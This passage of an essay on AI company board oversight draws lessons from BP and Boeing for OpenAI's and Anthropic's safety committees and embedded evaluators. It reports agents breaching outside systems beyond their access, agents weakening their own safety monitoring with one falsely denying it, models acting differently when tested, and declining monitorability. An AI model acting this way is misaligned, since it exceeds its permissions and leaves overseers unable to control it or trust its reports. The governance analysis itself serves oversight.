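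An AI equivalent would be a board that knew the company had skipped tests its published framework required for a popular model, and left the model on sale until a replacement was ready.

A second case concerned Teligent, a drug company that went bankrupt. In September 2025 the Court of Chancery let claims proceed against two former directors and two officers (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2025, *Rare Del. Oversight Ruling Sends Governance Wake-Up Call*). The claim that the directors had set up no adequate reporting system survived, but the claims that they had ignored red flags did not. According to Mondaq, the two officers, the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, had allegedly failed to tell the board about known regulatory problems. An AI company executive who learns that a model has misbehaved and keeps it from the board may therefore be in more legal danger than the directors.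 But a bankruptcy administrator brought the Teligent suit, so it did not have to overcome a sitting board's power to decide whether the company sues.

In early 2026 the Delaware Court of Chancery extended the duty when it let through a claim that directors and officers had ignored warnings of workplace sexual misconduct (Akin, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, 2026). But in *Marchner v. B. Riley Financial* it limited the duty, holding that directors' oversight concerns the company's own compliance and not misconduct by third parties, according to *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims* (Sultanian, 2026). This limit could matter a good deal for AI companies, because criminals who misuse a model are third parties. Shareholders would have to argue that the company had broken its own obligations to prevent the misuse.

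Plaintiffs whose claims survive a motion to dismiss are still far from winning. The first Caremark trial, over Blue Bell's listeria outbreak, ended in March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) predicted that the directors would win.

### Could shareholders still write the Boeing complaint?

The first Boeing plaintiffs relied heavily on company documents, but in March 2025 Delaware narrowed what shareholders can get through a books-and-records demand. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity. The statute limits them mainly to formal records, such as board and committee minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions. They generally need a compelling reason to get anything else, such as emails, and clear and convincing evidence that the specific record is essential. If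 a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

The table gives a rough guess at how the main evidence from the 2021 complaint would fare.

| Evidence against Boeing's directors | Available under the 2025 rules? |
|---|---|
| Committee charters and minutes that do not mention airplane safety | Yes |
| Materials for the 2011 decision to approve the MAX | Probably |
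| Talking points for the November 2018 call, which had no minutes | Perhaps, as the nearest equivalent |
| Muilenburg's emails to the board after the first crash | Doubtful, since the board was not taking a decision |
| Collins's emails about how Medtronic's board handled safety | Probably not |
| Employees' warnings and internal analyses of MCAS | Mostly not, but a congressional investigation had published many of them |

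Plaintiffs could probably still write the no-system claim, since it depended on what was missing from the formal record. They would have much less evidence of bad faith, because that evidence came largely from emails. Zurn's inference that missing evidence did not exist would also be weaker for the kinds of documents the company no longer has to hand over.

Shareholders cannot fill gaps in the company's documents by questioning witnesses before they write their complaint. In the door plug case, Zurn ruled in 2025 that they had to write it from books and records alone, according to *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit* (Today's General Counsel, 2025). More documents might not have saved that suit, because the shareholders had already conceded that they had "more than enough information".

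The change makes outside sources more valuable to an AI company's shareholders. They may have to rely on incident reports, whistleblowers and published evaluations instead of directors' emails, which shareholders used in the Boeing case.

### When was OpenAI's board told?

By mid-October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its AI agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In one of the most serious, an agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

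Neither date is the one a Delaware court would care about most, which is when the directors found out. The breach and the delay do not by themselves show that any director failed in a duty. The possibilities differ a great deal:

| What might have happened | Likely strength of a claim |
|---|---|
| Directors heard promptly and pressed for repairs and disclosure | Very weak |
| Directors heard promptly and knowingly let the company break a duty to report | Fairly strong, and similar to Regions Bank |
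| Executives knew but did not tell the directors | Stronger against the executives, as at Teligent; against the directors, it depends on whether they had set rules for reporting incidents |
| Nobody at OpenAI noticed for weeks | Weak, because even a good system can miss things |

A court would therefore want to know when staff first detected the breach, when senior executives learned of it, and what written rules, if any, governed which incidents go to the board and how fast. It would also ask whether any law required earlier notice. SB 53 probably did not, because it treats a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury.

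OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, belongs to the foundation, and its chair cannot sit on the company's board. Under the memorandum with the California Attorney General, the chair receives whatever safety information goes to the company's directors, but the memorandum sets no deadline for management to report an incident to the committee or the directors. If only the committee heard about the Medicare breach in June, the company's other directors might truthfully say they did not know. The company's shareholders might also find that the best-informed person, the committee's chair, was not a director of the company and so would be hard to sue.

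The later incidents may matter more. On 20 October OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so, according to ABC News's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). SB 53 does cover a model that deceives its developer to subvert monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is unclear whether these cases met that test.

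After so much publicity, OpenAI's directors could not plausibly say they were unaware of the problem. If a similar but much more harmful incident happened next year, a court would examine what they had done since the first one, as Zurn examined what Boeing's directors did between the two MAX crashes. They would be in a good position if the board minutes showed that they had asked how often agents had evaded monitoring and whether the fixes had worked.

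## What the two cases imply for safety expertise on AI company boards

BP's directors received reports that hid the problems at the company's worst refinery, and Boeing's received almost nothing on airplane safety. AI companies have already avoided some of these mistakes. OpenAI has two AI safety researchers on a board committee that can stop a release, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have let outside evaluators work inside the company. But nobody has a good way of measuring the danger from AI, a problem that BP's and Boeing's directors faced to a much smaller degree.

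The parallels with AI are inferences, because the people who investigated BP and Boeing were not thinking about AI.

### How an AI company could repeat the old failures

BP's injury rate and Boeing's "Go for Zero" statistics measured real dangers, but not the ones that caused the disasters. An AI company could make the same mistake by judging its safety from how often a finished model refuses harmful requests. That rate is useful because people do misuse models, but it is very weak evidence of whether the company's own agents will break out of their restrictions during training or testing.

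Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on the final version of a model could not have caught incidents like the one in which OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it is an evaluator that wants earlier access, but a test just before release can't prevent something that has already happened.

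Even a test of the right danger can give misleading results. AI companies publish scores on alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on these tests.

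BP's worldwide totals hid the danger at Texas City, and an AI company's totals could hide the risks of using its own models internally. Employees' agents may do a tiny fraction of the work that customers' agents do, but they can have access to the company's code and its next model. Apollo listed internal use among the places where the most severe risks may arise. Company totals could also hide the danger of a single training run. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI intends to let METR examine its largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for success. BP's directors never had a comparable study of Texas City.

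AI companies have probably done most to address the failure at Boeing, where the internal Safety Review Board could not reach the directors. California's SB 53 requires large developers to share employees' safety reports with directors every quarter, and some of OpenAI's outside evaluators can contact a board committee directly. The remaining danger is that employees may not trust the channel enough to use it, a problem Boeing discovered later.

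OpenAI has also put a committee in charge of overseeing safety, which Boeing had not done before the crashes. At Anthropic, it is less clear who makes the final decision on a dangerous model. It is harder to judge from outside whether the directors could challenge what management tells them, and that depends on what a report leaves out.

### An invented safety report

The following figures are invented. Suppose that an AI company's managers send the directors this summary every quarter:

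| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused in tests of the released model | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| Complaints about harmful answers, per million conversations | 14 | 9 |
| Agent tasks flagged by the monitoring system | 0.020% | 0.013% |
| Serious incidents | 0 | 0 |

The managers add that the share of flagged tasks has fallen by 35 percent, and that safety has improved overall.

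All of this could be true. But the first two rows are the equivalent of BP's injury rate, because they concern the answers that users get and not what agents do. The third row covers the right danger but combines every agent in the world. An expert director would ask for separate figures for the company's own agents:

| | Last quarter | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' agents: tasks | 40,000,000 | 60,000,000 |
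| Customers' agents: flagged | 7,600 (0.019%) | 6,000 (0.010%) |
| Company's own agents: tasks | 400,000 | 600,000 |
| Company's own agents: flagged | 400 (0.1%) | 1,800 (0.3%) |

The rate for the company's own agents has tripled. The summary hid this because those agents do only about 1 percent of the tasks.

A director with no technical background could have asked for this split, just as any BP director could have asked which refineries were the worst. It takes more knowledge to ask how much bad behavior the monitoring system misses. The company could find out by planting examples of bad behavior and counting how many the system flags. Suppose it caught 80 percent of them last quarter but only 40 percent this quarter, perhaps because a new model writes down less of its reasoning. Then, ignoring false alarms:

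true rate ≈ flagged rate ÷ share caught

For customers' agents, the estimate goes from 0.024 percent (0.019 ÷ 0.8) to 0.025 percent (0.010 ÷ 0.4), so the apparent improvement disappears. For the company's own agents, it rises sixfold, from 0.125 to 0.75 percent. These estimates assume that real misbehavior is about as easy to catch as planted misbehavior, and an expert would also question that assumption.

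The director might also ask how much of the company's internal work the system monitors, whether the model behaves differently when it detects a test, and how many fixes promised after earlier incidents are overdue. BP's directors needed to ask that last question about Texas City too. Neither BP's Orange Book nor this summary has targets, so a director reading either would also need to ask a much simpler question: what figure would make management stop?

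### What a close reading has already found

Outside experts have recently read some of Anthropic's risk reports in this way. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. It relied partly on a survey about how people in the company used the model. METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as negative. METR also thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse for the survey to prove much.

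METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion anyway, mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release. A board that had read only the original report would therefore have been right for inadequate reasons, and the same reasons may lead it to a false conclusion about the next model.

In the next case, which was closer, Anthropic told the public in August 2026 that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

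METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Unlike BP's directors, Anthropic's presumably had the private version. A director would still have needed to notice that "not yet" and 1.97 warrant rather different levels of concern, which takes careful reading more than knowledge of AI. The survey is better evidence for the value of expertise, because somebody had to know how such surveys go wrong and then look at the individual answers. A director who has a few days each quarter probably would not do that, whatever their background.

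### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's committee became more independent in September 2024, when chief executive Sam Altman left it. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee, which had made recommendations until then, also gained the power to supervise safety tests and delay launches. Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that it now has the final say on whether OpenAI releases a new model.

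Its chair, Zico Kolter, runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. When OpenAI (2024) announced his appointment, it described his research as mainly about AI safety, alignment and how reliably models perform. Kolter has safety expertise in the strict sense. The other members in 2024 included Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, and Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led US Cyber Command. Nakasone resembles the admirals that BP and Boeing recruited, but his field is closer to OpenAI's problems, since some of its agents have broken into other organizations' computers.

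Paul Christiano joined in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and helped develop a standard way of training models on people's judgments of their answers, according to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. He later founded a research center on alignment and advised the US government on testing AI models.

When he joined the OpenAI board, Christiano wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level (*Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, 2026). Two months later he put the chance of an AI takeover in the following year at about 10 percent (Constantin, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, 2026). He also said of AI companies' work on algorithms that "they should stop that right now". A BP director in 2004 would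 probably not have spoken this way about refineries.

Christiano's statements are good evidence that he is willing to disagree with management, but not that the committee has changed anything. Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents when Christiano joined, and outsiders mostly cannot see what the committee asks or decides.

The two experts also have less power outside the committee. Kolter can attend company board meetings but is not a member (Fortune, 2025), and Christiano is a non-voting observer. They can help stop a release, but they cannot vote when the company's directors choose a chief executive or approve a budget, and cost targets were a large part of the problem at BP. Both sit on the board of the foundation, which can remove the company's directors, so their indirect influence may be considerable.

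### Anthropic's trust and METR's embedded staff

Anthropic's arrangement depends more on who chooses the directors. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust do not manage the company, so their most important safety decision is probably whom they put on the board. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, is an AI researcher and a director, much as Boeing's Muilenburg was an engineer who ran the company and sat on its board. The trust would therefore do well to choose directors who can challenge Amodei on technical matters.

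Anthropic has gone further in giving outsiders access. In October, it announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). According to an InternetUA article (Syzov, 2026), the six researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. METR publishes its own assessments, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can remove information in categories agreed in advance, such as customers' data and details of how it builds its models, but METR may publicly criticize these redactions.

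These terms are better than the ones METR had just been working under. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks from August to October studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method.

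METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which could redact anything that was not public, removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic explained that it did not want to help other developers move faster. This is a respectable reason, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions. But a reader who wants to know whether the answer is nearer to 1.1 or 2.9 has to take much of METR's analysis on trust.

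### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) named four outside organizations that would work on the company's premises. Altman had earlier promised evaluators "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says the program is much more restrictive than that.

The terms differ by organization. The table compares some of them with METR's terms at Anthropic and with those of L. Duane Wilson, the refinery expert who monitored BP's progress after 2007.

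| Who | Work | Who gets the findings | Limits on publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; broad access | The public | Anthropic can redact narrow categories |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months | The public, in two reports | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models | The safety committee in full; the public in part | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing on models used only inside the company |
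| Goodfire at OpenAI | Studies the inner workings of models | Mainly OpenAI's researchers | Publishes some of what it learns |
| Wilson at BP | Five US refineries for at least five years | The chair of the board's safety committee | The committee issued the public report |

Goodfire's job is close to ordinary contract work, as Mowshowitz pointed out. It may improve OpenAI's models, but it is not much of a check on the company.

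Like Wilson, Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, gives its full findings to a board committee. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the lab will take no payment, can raise disputes directly with the committee, and will report which of its access requests OpenAI refused. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on those requests.

If Transluce finds something alarming in a model that OpenAI has not released, the ban on publishing results about internal models will keep the details out of its public report, but Kolter and Christiano should still learn them. Their committee may then be the only body independent of management that can read the evidence and act on it, so it needs an expert director even when there is an outside evaluator.

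Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work publicly. One limit, according to the terms Mowshowitz quoted, is that Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. This would have mattered a great deal at BP and Boeing, where some of the most revealing evidence came from workers describing their fears. An evaluator who heard an OpenAI employee describe similar fears might have to leave them out, though Apollo could disclose that OpenAI had refused to confirm something.

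### Can a company choose its own examiner?

BP paid for the Baker Panel, so company funding does not necessarily compromise an inquiry. But the panel disbanded after its inquiry, while METR and Apollo hope to keep working with AI companies for years, which gives them more reason to avoid conflict with them.

Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic could not take away. METR itself had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. A bank's auditor could not normally work under such conditions.

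The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but Anthropic can dismiss METR's staff, which a bank cannot do with its examiners. The criticism about independence is somewhat weaker, since METR had contradicted Anthropic on a few important points by November. Gyges also wrote before Anthropic announced the October terms, which let METR publish over the company's objections.

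Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic acknowledged, when announcing the arrangement, that pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture is so large that it hardly depends on Anthropic's money. But the people who depend least on AI companies often know least about their models. The leading experts on those models have usually worked for the companies or alongside their employees.

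Christiano, for example, gained some of his knowledge during four years at OpenAI. He now has to stay out of all matters involving OpenAI and all evaluations of AI models in his government job. OpenAI gained an expert director, but the government lost his help with the work he knows best. The oil industry had more such people. Wilson had retired from a rival company, and refineries in 2007 worked much as they had when he left. AI has few retired experts, and anyone who stopped following the field in 2021 would now be badly out of date.

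### Where the comparison with refineries and airplanes fails

After the Texas City explosion, investigators worked out the true level of liquid in the tower despite the misleading gauge. Nobody in the control room had known the level, but engineers understood the equipment well enough to calculate it. No one can calculate an AI model's tendency to resist human control in this way. Cotra wrote that there are "no settled methods" for measuring it, and that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify.

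The contrast with AI is partly one of degree, because safety was also hard to assess in the oil and aviation industries. The oil industry had no standard indicators for process safety until 2010, and Boeing badly misjudged how quickly pilots would react to MCAS. Unlike a pipe, however, an AI model can behave differently when it detects a test, so a good result may partly reflect the test itself.

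The problem also seems to be getting worse. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, reported in December that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). Companies often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning, so less written reasoning means less to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that some properties that make monitoring possible were weakening faster than they had expected.

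A director would therefore have to ask for a measure of how well a monitor works, as well as for its results. One such measure is the share of planted misbehavior that the monitor catches, but that share could change with every model. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

AI companies also have much shorter accident records. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel warned that time without an accident can breed complacency: "People can forget to be afraid." Suppose a model has completed 10 million tasks with no serious incident. If each task carries the same independent risk, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10 million, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, a billion tasks would produce about 300 serious incidents. By then the company may have a more capable model with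 a different rate.

Regulators are weaker in AI as well. OSHA could inspect Texas City and fine BP, and the FAA could ground the MAX. Britain's AI Security Institute has no such power. Anthropic declined to let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026). The institute said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was not trying to impose requirements, though its work might inform formal standards later.

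The AI companies are also controlled differently from BP. Ordinary shareholders could in principle have voted out BP's directors, but Anthropic's founders hold most of the votes for the board seats that the trust does not fill. If the founders and the trust both ignored an expert on the board, the expert could do little except resign. OpenAI's experts sit on the body that controls the company, a stronger position than any the CSB asked BP to create.

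### Do these differences make expert directors more useful?

There is a good case that AI company boards need safety expertise. After 2010, a BP director could have asked management for the industry's standard list of safety indicators and compared BP with its competitors. A director of an AI company has no such list, so someone on the board has to judge whether management picked the right tests, and general business experience doesn't help much with that.

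Secrecy strengthens the case for safety expertise on AI company boards. BP could have published a list of its overdue pipe inspections without revealing much of use to Shell. An AI company's best evidence about danger may also help competitors build better models, so the company will often redact it for reasons that are not purely self-serving. Directors can read the evidence in full, but if none of them understands it, the evaluators' findings are much less likely to affect what the company does.

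A director can also act sooner than a legislature. A company may train a dangerous model and use it internally for months before it needs anyone's permission to sell it, but the committee can ask about that model at its next meeting.

The first argument against relying on expert directors is that AI experts disagree with one another. AI researchers may disagree enormously about whether a model is dangerous, whereas process safety engineers who examined the blowdown drum at Texas City would probably have agreed that it was too small. A company that appoints an AI expert is therefore, to some extent, choosing which opinion its board will hear. OpenAI deserves credit for choosing Christiano, but another company could find a well-qualified researcher who thinks the danger is trivial.

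Competition is another problem, because a director who persuades one company to delay a model does nothing to stop its rivals. Other directors will point this out. Cotra argued that lastingly reducing the risk will probably require industry-wide technical standards, including international ones. Directors are also responsible for their company's interests, and even a company with a public mission has to cover its costs. But most of the harm from an AI disaster might fall on people outside the company.

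Christiano seems to accept part of this argument. He wrote that his appointment was not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices, and that people should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders probably shouldn't rely on his presence as an expert on the committee if he doesn't want them to.

However, outside oversight has also failed. The FAA certified the MAX, and independent auditors had examined the fuel depot at Buncefield before it exploded. A regulator that lacks experts will depend on what the company tells it, much as BP's board did. For now, the rules on AI mostly require companies to write plans and follow them, which leaves the hardest judgments to the companies. Expert directors look more necessary while this lasts, even if good regulation would eventually do more.

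### A director, an adviser or a monitor?

If an AI company could have only one of the three, a monitor who publishes would probably be the best choice. The clearest failure at both BP and Boeing was that useful information did not reach the directors, and six full-time researchers will find far more of that information than one part-time director. Publication also gives the directors a reason to respond, because other people will know what they have read.

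An adviser who reports only to a committee is the weakest of the three. BP's experience with Wilson suggests that such an adviser can monitor one part of a company for years while repairs there remain overdue and risks grow elsewhere. At an AI company, the part that needs monitoring may change every few months, so an adviser with a fixed assignment could easily spend a year on the safeguards of a model the company no longer uses.

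But a monitor cannot stop a release, and secrecy limits what it can publish. Expert directors can help with both problems if they receive the monitor's full findings and have the power to act. OpenAI's arrangement with Transluce has this structure, though six weeks with a handful of models is a small start. Anthropic gives METR much better access than OpenAI gives Transluce. A company that combined Anthropic's access with a committee like OpenAI's would have better oversight than either company has now.

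It would be sensible to have at least two safety experts on the committee, partly because they will disagree and partly because the other directors may leave safety to a single expert. The experts should be free to send evaluators wherever the danger seems to be, without asking management to define the assignment.

The companies could also publish how many of the evaluators' recommendations they have accepted and how many are overdue. These counts would reveal almost nothing about how to build a model. Even a director with no expertise could have seen that the falling completion rate for safety fixes at Texas City was worrying.
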